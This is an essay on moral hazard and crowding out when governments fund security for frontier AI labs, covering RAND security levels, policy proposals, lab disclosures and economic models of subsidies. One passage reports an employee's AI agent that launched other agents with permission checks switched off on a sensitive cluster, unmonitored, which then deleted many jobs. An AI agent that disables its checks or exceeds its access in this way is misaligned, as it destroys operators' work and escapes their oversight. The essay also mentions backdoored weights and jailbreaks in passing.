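# Moral hazard and crowding out when governments pay for AI lab security

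## What it means for a government to pay for AI lab security

Several American policy writers want the federal government to pay part of the cost of protecting the most capable AI models from theft by foreign states. Frontier labs, the companies that develop those models, mostly pay for that protection themselves. The proposals range from free intelligence briefings to government-owned data centres, and all of them raise the same concerns. A lab that receives public help may spend less of its own money on security, which economists call crowding out. It may also take less care because someone else bears part of any loss, which they call moral hazard. It may blame the government after a breach, or build faster because it has the extra protection.

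No government has yet paid for AI lab security on a large enough scale to measure the effects. Predictions about how labs would respond therefore rest on economic models and on what happened when governments subsidised or insured other industries, both of which are weaker evidence than observing labs directly.

### What foreign states want to steal

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, stored in a file. Producing the weights takes a great deal of computing and research. A thief who copies the file has the model and can skip the training and most of that research, though they still need chips to run it.

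*Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a Georgetown University centre on technology and security, warned that the Chinese Communist Party could use stolen weights to rapidly adapt American models to its own ends. *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo to the White House by Rosen and Covino, added that theft of weights, training data or research insights could shorten a rival's development time and help it find weak points in systems already in use. An intruder who can reach the weights may also be able to alter them, for instance by planting a backdoor.

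AI labs have more to protect than their model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Leon Ding, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI documents. *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith's 2026 testimony to the House intelligence committee, discusses that case alongside distillation, in which a rival questions a model at scale and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation doesn't require access to the weights, so securing them better doesn't stop it. Money for "lab security" can therefore pay for quite different things, only some of which protect the weights.

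For the file itself the usual yardstick comes from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* set out five security levels, each defined by the attacker that a lab at that level can probably keep out:

- SL1 stops amateurs. RAND's benchmark is one capable person with a few days and up to $1,000.
- SL2 stops professionals looking for an easy target: one skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000.
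- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders. The benchmark is about ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million, or someone who already has access.
- SL4 stops the routine operations of the leading state cyber agencies, on the order of a hundred people working for a year with up to $10 million.
- SL5 is meant to stop the same agencies when the target is a top priority: around a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion.

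The budgets are what an attacker would spend, not what defence would cost, but they may explain why the argument about public money concerns the top of the scale. Many companies pay for protection against criminals as a cost of doing business, but few have reason to plan for an opponent prepared to spend a billion dollars on attacking them alone.

### The case for public money

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, a co-author of the RAND scale, proposed a two-to-three-year national programme that would give the United States the means to reach SL5. Nevo grants that labs have strong reasons to guard their intellectual property, but gives two reasons why they will still buy too little security.

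External harm is the part of the damage from a breach that falls on people other than the lab. Nevo's example is a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in wartime. The backdoor doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a theft would do $10 billion of harm, of which the lab would bear $1 billion, and a $50 million security measure would cut the chance of theft by two percentage points. The measure would be worth $200 million to society as a whole, but only $20 million of that would go to the lab, so a lab that considered only its own finances would reject it.

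Nevo's other reason is competition between labs. Heavy security costs money and slows staff down, so a lab that adopts it alone falls behind its rivals. Each lab might adopt it if the others did, but still has reason to wait for them.

Both arguments explain why labs underinvest, but they don't establish that the government should pay. A rule binding every lab would remove the competitive penalty at little cost to the taxpayer, and liability would make each lab pay for at least part of the harm it does to others. Nevo leaves room for this, saying that once the tools for SL5 exist, the government could require labs to adopt them, reward labs for doing so, or leave the choice to the labs.

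The better argument for public provision is that SL5 requires some capabilities that labs cannot buy. Feith told the committee that American labs face states with "capabilities and intelligence that no private company can match". A lab can hire people to test its defences, but it cannot hire the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals-intelligence service, to attack it with the methods a hostile state would use. Nevo judged that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a determined operation by a leading state, and that nobody was likely to build one without government support. The attack routes in the essay include bribery, planted job candidates, signals leaking from equipment and armed break-in. A corporate security department can prepare for some of these, but others are normally handled by a counterintelligence service.

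A 2025 commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence policy site, likened labs working toward artificial general intelligence to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs. On that view, it is a mistake to treat defence against a foreign intelligence service as a job for a company alone.

Taken alone, the argument about capability supports having the government supply intelligence, testing and perhaps a few special buildings, with labs paying for everything they can buy. The argument about external harm supports subsidising ordinary security too, because labs also buy too little of that. Those subsidies are the most likely to pay for something a lab would have bought anyway.

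### What the money would buy

It is more useful to sort the proposals by what the government pays for than by how much they would cost. A fixed amount of help doesn't change the price a lab pays for the next unit of security. Reimbursing a share of the lab's spending lowers that price. A promise to cover losses leaves the price unchanged but makes security less valuable to the lab. There is no reason to expect labs to respond to all three in the same way.

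#### Fixed help, in money or in kind

A block grant is a fixed sum, or fixed help in kind, that does not depend on what the lab spends. Most current proposals are block grants, and nearly all the help they offer is in kind. Feith proposed a "security compact" in which the government would provide classified threat intelligence, investigative help, staff vetting and quick coordination after an incident. In return, labs would have to meet serious standards on privileged access, monitoring, outside suppliers and incident response. Rosen and Covino proposed that the NSA offer AI developers and their data centres the voluntary threat detection it already offers other industries. Neither proposal estimates what this help would cost. The only sum in Rosen and Covino's memo, at least $84 million a year, would go to the government's own AI testing centre.

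Nevo would have the agencies do more. The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead quarterly "live-fire" attacks on strategically important AI systems, using physical intrusion, deception of staff and software flaws that the makers don't know about. Labs would have to fix critical findings quickly, so a free test that uncovers an expensive problem can increase a lab's own spending rather than crowd it out. Nevo also wants federal research agencies to fund work on tamper-resistant hardware and on software that can be mathematically proven secure, some of it jointly with AI companies. This funding is closer to a cash grant, but it would pay for research that any lab could later use.

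A government can also use loans to improve security. In advice to the federal government, IFP (2025), the think tank that published Nevo's essay, suggested using lending powers under the Defense Production Act to speed the building of data centres "while requiring enhanced security measures". The Act lets the president steer industry towards defence needs. The public money would support construction, with security as a condition.

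#### A share of what the lab spends

A matching subsidy pays a set share of what a lab spends on security. The main example is the *AI Security Tax Incentive*, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed to Congress in 2025. A developer would get a tax credit worth 25 per cent of its qualifying investment in research on security and responsible development. To claim it, the developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings (with redactions where needed for security) and maintain a public policy on how it handles dangerous capabilities. The group recommended that the credit expire after ten years.

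The credit is less closely tied to security than its name suggests. Security is one of eight qualifying fields, alongside fairness, transparency and human-AI collaboration, so a lab could collect the full credit without spending any more on guarding its weights. The definition of security covers the *development* of protections, so running costs such as guards, staff vetting and round-the-clock monitoring may not count.

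The value of the credit is also unclear. *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel's explanation of the proposal for the same group, uses the example of a developer with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying investment. A true credit of 25 per cent would take $10 million off the developer's tax bill, so the public would pay for a quarter of the research. But Haykel also calls the $10 million a tax-exempt portion of income. Exempting $10 million from the 21 per cent federal corporate tax would save the company $2.1 million, and the public would pay for about 5 per cent of the research.

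The rule that a developer must spend more than it did the year before only weakly ensures that the credit rewards new investment rather than existing work, though Haykel presents it as a guarantee. In the worked example, the 25 per cent credit applies to the whole $40 million, so a developer that spent $39 million the year before would collect $10 million for adding $1 million of research. A fast-growing company whose research budget was going to rise anyway would qualify without changing its plans.

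#### Facilities that the government owns

The largest item in Nevo's plan is a set of data centres built to SL5. Federal agencies would begin with a feasibility study, then fund small pilots that could run finished models but not train new ones. In an emergency, the pilots could also house a model that turned out, after training, to need much better protection than its maker had. Full-scale construction would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites and run them through partnerships like those that run the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Rosen and Covino asked only for a small pilot to find out whether such protection works and what it costs.

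A publicly owned facility subsidizes labs only if the rent they pay does not cover its full cost. If they paid nothing, it would be the largest in-kind subsidy on offer. Nevo does not specify a rent, and the effect on labs' own budgets depends heavily on it.

#### A promise to bear the loss

A loss guarantee is a government's promise to cover part of the loss after a breach, whether through insurance, a cap on liability or a rescue. Neither Nevo nor Feith asks for one, and the tax credit does not contain one. It still belongs in the scheme because governments have given such guarantees to other industries they considered strategic. These include civil nuclear power, the comparison made in *War on the Rocks*. American reactor operators have had a legal cap on their liability since 1957. A guarantee can also arise without any law, if a lab believes that the government would have to rescue it.

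The newest contribution, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), published in *Just Security* on 30 November, argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility and not as a private business decision. This claim is about who is responsible, which comes before any choice about how to pay, so one could accept it and favour intelligence sharing, public data centres or an unfunded mandate. It matters most for blame, because if security is the government's responsibility, a breach is partly the government's failure.

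### What exists in December 2026

The United States has offered labs help in kind but has not set up a fund for their security. The two presidential documents that come closest, both from June 2026, provide no new money for one.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, on 2 June. One of its stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. The only passage about grants in the Federal Register text, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave the White House budget office 30 days to find out whether existing programmes had money for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection". These tools find flaws in software, which is different from guarding a lab's weights. The order relies on existing appropriations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out.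 It leaves unclear who would fund even the new clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump told the Treasury to form.

Three days later, Trump went further in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The help may include threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, assistance with vetting, better physical and cyber security for data centres, and joint research that companies could not do alone. This is close to what Feith and Nevo describe, but without the standards that Feith would ask of labs in return. The memorandum also called for a roadmap towards high-security AI computing facilities. These would resemble Nevo's data centres in construction more than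 in purpose, because they would serve national security agencies. Everything in the memorandum depends on Congress having provided the money.

Congress sets defence policy and permits programmes through authorisation acts, and supplies the money through appropriations acts. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that section 1513 of the authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a framework of cyber and physical security practices and apply it to contractors that develop, store or host AI for the military. The paper's account of the act's main AI provisions includes no payment to labs for security. Some public money may still reach them indirectly, since a contractor that must meet a costlier standard can try to recover the cost in the price it charges the Pentagon.

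Money for lab security could still be added to either of the defence bills for fiscal year 2027. Both bills were still before Congress in the autumn. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the authorisation act by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In the earlier drafts, Basumallik and colleagues identified AI provisions on autonomous weapons, procurement, AI agents and incident reporting within the Pentagon. The Senate Appropriations Committee's version of the spending bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a committee draft on 15 November.

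### Three ways that help can change behaviour

Crowding out happens when private spending falls because public spending on the same thing has risen. For policy, the important quantity is the net increase in total spending, which economists call additionality. Suppose a lab spends $100 million a year on security. If the government adds $40 million and the lab then cuts its own budget to $70 million, total security spending rises by $10 million, or 25 cents for each public dollar.

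Moral hazard arises when people take less care to avoid a loss because someone else will bear it. A driver who buys the full damage waiver on a rental car will squeeze into a parking space that they would pass up in their own car, because the rental company will pay for any scratch. Crowding out can occur even when no one else bears the loss. A lab that bears all of its own losses may still cut its security budget when the government provides free help.

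Risk compensation means responding to better protection by taking more risk elsewhere. A driver who fits winter tyres, for example, might take a snowy road at 80 kilometres an hour instead of 60, which uses up part of the safety the tyres added. Similarly, a lab with better-guarded weights might train a more dangerous model sooner than it would otherwise have dared. Theft would then be less likely but would do more harm if it happened.

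Applied to public money for AI labs, these ideas lead to four questions:

1. Would labs cut their own security spending? The danger is greatest for help that a lab would otherwise have bought, such as ordinary security testing. It is slight for classified intelligence, which no lab can buy.
2. Would labs take fewer precautions because the state bears part of the loss? This depends on guarantees, including any that labs merely expect.
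3. Would labs pass the blame for a breach to the government? Shared work makes this easier. The Congressional Research Service noted that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target, so a leak might even begin on the government's side.
4. Would labs develop AI faster? Nevo argued that building the tools for SL5 would not in itself slow AI progress. Whether having them would speed it up is a different matter, and it depends on how far the fear of theft holds labs back today.

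## What labs already do to protect their models, and what they leave out

Public money can displace only what a lab would have spent anyway. If a lab buys no protection against foreign intelligence services, giving it that protection for free displaces none of its spending. The risk of waste therefore depends on what protection labs buy today, which attackers it is meant to stop, and what they would buy in the future without government help. Most of the evidence in this section comes from Anthropic, which discloses far more about which attackers it defends against than about how much it spends.

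### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level at which a lab can probably keep out criminal syndicates and insiders. The newspaper learned of the rating from two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has looked into both labs' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

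There are reasons to treat the rating as approximate. Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters, which also ran the story, could not verify it. An outside reviewer cannot confirm that a control is switched on or find one that the company has not disclosed, so the rating could be too high or too low. Rosen also has a policy position, which is that Washington should give labs classified threat assessments and specialist help (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

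The rating matters less than it otherwise would, because Anthropic had already said in August that its defences were not built to stop the most capable states.

Labs may not keep out even the ordinary attackers at the lower end of the scale. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September with the help of an Anthropic model. Their team of three was much smaller than the team of about ten in RAND's benchmark for SL3. The break-in doesn't disprove the rating, because a company's weights should sit behind further controls, but it suggests that labs have not yet bought all the ordinary security they need.

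### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic published its second risk report, covering February to July, on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, goes through the report's appendix on weight security. The protections in that appendix belong to a package that Anthropic calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which does not correspond to RAND's SL3.

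Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and states that string together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer can currently stop them. Excluding sophisticated insiders fits the reported rating, since RAND expects a lab at SL3 to withstand someone who already has access.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it counted more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The August report lists ten of them. For example, two people must approve any access to the weights, computers run only approved software, and staff with special cloud privileges have to log in again every hour.

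Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the file is so large, the limit slows a theft and gives defenders time to notice it. For example, a one-terabyte file would take about 28 hours to copy out at 10 megabytes a second, and nearly twelve days at 1 megabyte a second.

Outsiders cannot tell how well these protections work. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, then redacted the caveats without saying which controls they applied to. The report also describes failures that ordinary attackers could easily exploit. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. They did not reach the weights, and Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

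In another case, an employee's AI agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody was monitoring them. Anthropic found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs.

For now, the most capable attackers are largely outside both Anthropic's plans and the federal government's. Former officials told the House intelligence committee in July that American agencies had fallen behind China's efforts to steal technology, as Defense One reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Despite Trump's June memorandum, the White House has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it ordered for quantum research.

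### How the commitments have loosened

Anthropic has narrowed its security promises twice since the start of 2025, while its models were becoming more capable.

Anthropic made the first change in May 2025, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Before then, the only insiders explicitly outside the ASL-3 standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revision, which Anthropic (2026) called minor in its log of changes to the policy, extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised.

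Anthropic activated ASL-3 because many people might use an unguarded model to help make weapons. It judged this more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought they added little to the risk.

That may be right about weapons, but the reasoning leaves out the risk of a rival state getting a copy of the model, which is what advocates of public funding worry about most. A lab can follow its own policy faithfully and still have no reason to spend money on preventing that.

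The second change was larger. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite split this commitment in two. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do in one column, and what it recommends to the whole industry in another. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

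The columns differ most on state attackers. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry. Its own plan is protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could automate AI research, it again recommends about SL4 across the industry. Its own plan for those models includes ambitious research projects on security against "the world's best-resourced attackers". It also includes central logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of insider misconduct.

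Anthropic says this is because a developer acting alone would fall behind while those with the weakest protections set the pace. Other labs had already qualified their commitments in similar ways. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind matched dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels but presented the levels as recommendations for the industry as a whole. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

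Anthropic's weaker promise does not prove that its security spending fell, and it may well have spent more in 2026 than in 2025 as it grew. But given the changes, nobody can assume that Anthropic had committed to paying for SL4, or that a subsidy for SL4 would only replace Anthropic's own spending.

### What labs spend, and what they could afford

Each lab's security budget would be the natural baseline, but Anthropic's policy and its log of changes, which describe controls in detail, don't give their cost or the number of people who run them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what labs say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity, and wants the government to require more of them, but Faisal's and Mehta's accounts of her remarks contain no figures.

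Even a published security budget would be hard to interpret, because two labs with the same protection could report very different figures. Labs run their models partly on computers that belong to cloud companies, so the price of computing probably includes some of the cost of guards, locked buildings and network defence. Security budgets also leave out the hours that researchers lose while waiting for a second person to approve their access.

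It is easier to judge whether a lab could pay for more security. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, most of them for computing and infrastructure.

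Anthropic could afford to spend an extra $500 million a year on security, but its investors would notice. An extra $125 million in the third quarter would have taken 0.7 per cent of revenue and raised the operating loss by 22 per cent, to $692 million.

The data centres that Nevo proposed would cost tens of billions of dollars. A $30 billion programme would equal about 3 per cent of Anthropic's spending commitments, but the company has yet to pay those bills, and they buy computing that brings in revenue. A fortified site that served the same customers at a higher cost would be harder to finance.

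For anything short of that, lack of money is a poor explanation for what Anthropic leaves out. The more likely reasons are that much of the harm from a theft would fall on others and that strict security slows research. This weakens a common argument for a subsidy, that it lets a company buy security it wants but can't afford. A lab with $17 billion of quarterly revenue can already afford most of the ordinary security it wants.

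### How much there is to displace

Labs already spend money on keeping criminals out, so public money for that purpose can replace theirs. They appear to spend little on stopping the most capable states, so public money for that purpose has much less to replace. The labs' budgets for each purpose are unknown, so this is an inference from the attackers Anthropic plans for and the security levels the two labs have reportedly reached.

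Suppose a lab spends $200 million a year on security against criminals and $10 million on research into stopping attacks by states, and the government then provides $100 million of help.

- If the help goes to ordinary security, the lab could cut its own budget by the full $100 million, and total spending would not rise at all.
- If the help goes to state-level defence and can replace only the lab's spending on the same thing, the lab can cut at most $10 million. Total spending rises by at least $90 million, or 90 cents for each public dollar.

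These are limits rather than forecasts, because a lab might not cut anything. They also depend on how closely the public help resembles what the lab buys. The table compares help that the government has offered or Nevo has proposed with protections that Anthropic has announced, mostly in a list of plans from October 2024. The last column is a judgement about each pair rather than a measurement.

| Public help | What Anthropic has announced | Room for displacement |
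|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests of a lab's defences | Outside testers and an in-house security team | Large |
| Attacks using secret state methods | The same testers, without those methods | Small, unless the lab then cancels its commercial tests |
| Classified threat intelligence | Intelligence from other sources | Small |
| Better physical security | Regular sweeps for intruders and listening devices | Moderate |
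| Research on stopping the most capable states | "Moonshot" security projects, under way by April 2026 | Some, and probably growing |
| Government data centres built to SL5 | No facility at that level | Small for the special features, large for the ordinary ones |

Nevo wants federal agencies to fund research, which is also the only kind of state-level defence that Anthropic itself has promised to pay for. A grant for work the company had already scheduled could displace private money, even though the work is meant to defend against foreign intelligence services.

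The 90-cent figure is too optimistic for some kinds of help, such as the data centres. A building that can withstand a foreign intelligence service also keeps out burglars and criminal hackers. A lab that moved its models there could stop paying for guards, monitoring and network defences at the site it left. In the example above, it might save $60 million of its ordinary security budget on top of the $10 million for research. Then $100 million of public help would add only $30 million to total spending, although the full $100 million was meant for defence against states.

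The total would still understate what the public got. If the lab had no other way to reach SL5, even $30 million of net spending could buy protection that did not exist before. Additionality measures only added spending, and a dollar spent on tamper-resistant hardware does more against a foreign state than one spent on a fourth test of the office network.

### Whether labs would have spent more later

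The right baseline for judging displacement is what labs would have spent in the future without public help. Current spending may be a misleading substitute, because there are good reasons to expect that amount to rise. If it does, a programme that adds a lot of security in its first year may mostly replace private money a few years later.

Stealing model weights is becoming more tempting as other ways to get at a model's abilities get harder. Anthropic said in its August report that it keeps closing those other routes, with stricter checks on customers and defences against distillation. The company also expects attackers to gain from better AI faster than defenders do, and it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

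Some of the models worth stealing never reach customers. Anthropic was making heavy internal use of an unreleased system, which it called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Stealing this model would give a rival something distillation could not, because outsiders cannot query it.

A lab should be willing to pay more to protect its weights as they become more valuable, at least for the part of the loss that it would bear itself. Anthropic says it is investing heavily to reach the standard it does not yet meet. Under its policy, if it had strong evidence that all its frontier competitors could contain catastrophic risk, it would also have to match or exceed their protection, and would delay development until it did.

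So far there is only weak evidence that labs adopt protection against state-level attackers as their models become more valuable. Anthropic's models became far more valuable between early 2025 and the summer of 2026, but over the same period it excluded more insiders from its security standard and stopped treating the highest protections as a condition of going ahead alone. Its promise to match competitors has little force while none of them can stop state-level attackers either. The moonshot projects are the clearest sign of progress toward stronger protection, but they are still research and their results may take years to reach a data centre.

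New rules could change spending faster. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI itself asks governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. A general duty like this might require little more than labs already do against criminals, while a rule requiring SL4 would force them to start paying for defence against states.

Future spending can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose the lab that spends $10 million on state-level defence this year would, without public help, spend $50 million next year and $150 million the year after. The government gives it $100 million in each of the three years, all for state-level defence, and the lab cuts its own spending on that defence by a dollar for each public dollar until it has none left to cut. It would cut $10 million, then $50 million, then $100 million. Of the $300 million in public money, $160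 million would replace the lab's own spending and $140 million would be additional, or about 47 cents per public dollar. Someone who assumed the lab would keep spending $10 million a year would have predicted 90 cents.

The same reasoning favours paying early for defences that labs are not yet planning to buy, and reviewing the payments as labs' plans change. Once the government enforces a rule requiring SL4, a lab has to reach that level whoever pays. A grant would then mostly shift the cost from the lab to the taxpayer, unless it paid for protection beyond what the rule requires.

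## How public money can replace a lab's own spending

The examples above assumed how much a lab would cut from its own budget. How much it would choose to cut depends on why it spends money on security at all. Economists usually assume that a company keeps spending until another dollar would save it less than a dollar of expected losses. Whether public help replaces the company's money depends on whether the help changes the level of security spending at which that happens.

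Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modeled how a company chooses how much to spend on protecting its information, given the chance of a breach and the loss it would cause. The version below adds public money and applies the model to a lab's weights. Its figures are invented, so the differences between kinds of help are more informative than the dollar amounts.

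### What the lab chooses on its own

Let *s* be total spending in a year on protecting the weights, which is the lab's own spending *x* plus public spending *g*. The chance that a thief gets the weights that year is

p(s) = p0 × exp(−s/k)

Here *p0* is the chance of theft if nobody spends anything on security, and *k* sets how much it costs to reduce that chance. If *p0* is 20 per cent and *k* is $0.2 billion, every $139 million spent on security halves the risk. The first $139 million cuts it from 20 per cent to 10 and the next from 10 to 5, so each additional $139 million removes less risk than the one before.

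If a theft costs the lab *L*, the lab chooses *x* to minimise the sum of its expected loss and its security bill:

p(s) × L + x

An extra dollar of security reduces the expected loss by p(s) × L / k. The lab stops when that saving has fallen to one dollar, which gives

x = k × ln(p0 × L / k) − g

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number.

Suppose a theft would cost the lab $50 billion. Without public help, the lab spends $782 million a year on security, which leaves a 0.4 per cent chance of theft.

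Now suppose that the theft would also do $450 billion of harm to others, bringing the total to $500 billion. The best amount for society would be $1.243 billion of security spending, which would cut the chance of theft to 0.04 per cent. The lab spends 63 per cent of that amount but leaves ten times as much risk. If it spent another $1 million, its own expected loss would fall by $1 million and everyone else's by $9 million.

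### Grants and matching subsidies

Suppose the government gives the lab $0.3 billion of security as a block grant. If the lab kept its own spending at $0.782 billion, the chance of theft would fall to 0.09 per cent. But at that level of risk, the last $1 million of the lab's money would save it only about $223,000 in expected losses. The lab therefore cuts its own spending until the last dollar again saves it a dollar in expected losses, which happens after a cut of exactly $0.3 billion. Total spending and the chance of theft are then the same as before the grant.

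A matching subsidy does change the lab's choice. If the government pays half of every security bill, the lab keeps buying until the last dollar of protection saves it only 50 cents. Total spending rises to $0.921 billion and the chance of theft halves to 0.2 per cent. The public pays about $0.461 billion for $0.139 billion of extra security, so each public dollar adds about 30 cents of security spending. The other 70 cents replaces money the lab would have spent anyway.

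If a lab bears 10 per cent of the harm from a theft, a 90 per cent match means it pays 10 cents for each dollar of security, and its own interest leads it to choose the level of security that is best for society. In this model, the ideal match always equals the share of the harm that falls on other people.

| Public help | Lab pays ($bn) | Public pays ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Chance of theft | Extra security per public dollar |
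|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.782 | 0 | 0.782 | 0.40% | – |
| Block grant of $0.3bn | 0.482 | 0.300 | 0.782 | 0.40% | 0 cents |
| 25% match | 0.630 | 0.210 | 0.840 | 0.30% | 27 cents |
| 50% match | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.921 | 0.20% | 30 cents |
| 90% match | 0.124 | 1.119 | 1.243 | 0.04% | 41 cents |
| Block grant of $1.243bn | 0 | 1.243 | 1.243 | 0.04% | 37 cents |

The 25 per cent match corresponds to the most generous reading of the proposed AI security tax credit.

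Under the 90 per cent match, the lab's own spending falls by 84 per cent while the chance of theft falls by 90 per cent. A fall in private spending therefore does not by itself show that a programme has reduced security. An auditor who looked only at the lab's budget would see spending fall after both the small grant, which achieved nothing, and the large match, which achieved everything the government wanted.

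A programme with low additionality can still be worth its cost. The 50 per cent match adds only 30 cents of security per public dollar, but it cuts the expected harm from theft from $2 billion a year to $1 billion, which is worth far more than the $461 million the public pays. The objection to the match is that it is unfair, since about $322 million of the public money pays for security the lab was already willing to fund.

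### Why a grant can disappear completely

Economists found a similar result for charities and other shared goods that people fund voluntarily. The classic paper is Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists among its surprises that a fixed tax on givers to fund the same good crowds out their gifts dollar for dollar. If the government takes $100 from a donor and passes it to the charity, the donor can give $100 less, leaving both with as much money as before.

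The lab's case differs because the taxpayer provides the money. A donor who received $100 of free help for their favourite charity would be $100 better off, and might cut their own donation by less than $100. In the model, a lab that received the same help would cut its own security spending by the full $100, because it buys security only to avoid losses, and having more money doesn't make those losses larger. A lab short of cash might behave more like the donor.

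The match can also fail if the government pays for it from a fixed security budget. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of lecture notes, analyzes a government that pays a subsidy out of fixed tax revenue and spends the rest on the same good. Suppose a fixed federal fund pays half of a lab's security bills and spends the remainder on protecting that lab directly. When the lab spends another dollar, it gets 50 cents back, but the fund has 50 cents less to spend on protecting it. The lab has paid 50 cents for 50 cents of extra security, so the subsidy has not made security cheaper. The match in the table works because the government finds the extra money elsewhere.

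Displacement is smaller when people value their own contribution as well as the total. The lecture notes give the example of "warm glow", the satisfaction of having given. A lab could keep its own programme for more commercial reasons, such as customers asking about it or wanting to control the systems that guard its most valuable asset. Andreoni's *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* also found incomplete crowding out when participants in a laboratory experiment were taxed.

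A lab cannot fully offset a large enough grant, because it can cut only what it already spends. In the example, the first $782 million of public money adds nothing to total spending, and every dollar after that adds a dollar. A $1 billion grant therefore adds $218 million. The less a lab already spends on a kind of defence, the smaller the grant needed to increase total spending on it.

Gordon and Loeb's work sets a rough upper limit on how much private spending there could be for public money to displace. For two broad families of risk curve, one of which includes the curve used here, they proved that a company should never spend more than about 37 per cent of the loss it would expect with no added security. The lab in the example would expect to lose $10 billion a year, so its limit is $3.7 billion a year, and it spends less than a quarter of that. The limit depends on the shape of the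 curve. Maréchal, Mermoud and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups*, cite work by Willemson in which relaxing the original assumptions raised the limit to between 50 and 100 per cent.

Gordon and Loeb also warned that they did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assumed a company that cares only about average results, whereas a lab that feared a ruinous theft would spend more on security. They also assumed that a company can buy security in small amounts, but many of the protections in the proposals, such as a guarded building, must be bought whole. A small grant might therefore leave a lab's plans for the building unchanged, or it might be just enough to make the lab cancel it.

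### Help that the lab cannot buy

The dollar-for-dollar cut also depends on public and private money reducing the same risk. Gordon and Loeb briefly considered a company that faces some risk it cannot reduce at any price. Suppose foreign intelligence services add two percentage points to the lab's yearly chance of theft, and nothing the lab can buy would change this. The lab still spends $0.782 billion to defend against the attackers it can stop. If the government shares classified intelligence that halves the added risk, the lab has no reason to cut its own budget, and expected harm falls by $5 billion a year.

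Government help can displace a lab's own spending even when the lab couldn't have bought that help. Suppose the government provided a secret tool that stopped nine in ten of the attacks that the lab's own security is meant to stop. The lab would treat the tool as $461 million of free protection and cut its own spending to $322 million, and the chance of theft would return to 0.4 per cent. Classified help avoids displacement only to the extent that it deals with attackers the lab wasn't already paying to stop.

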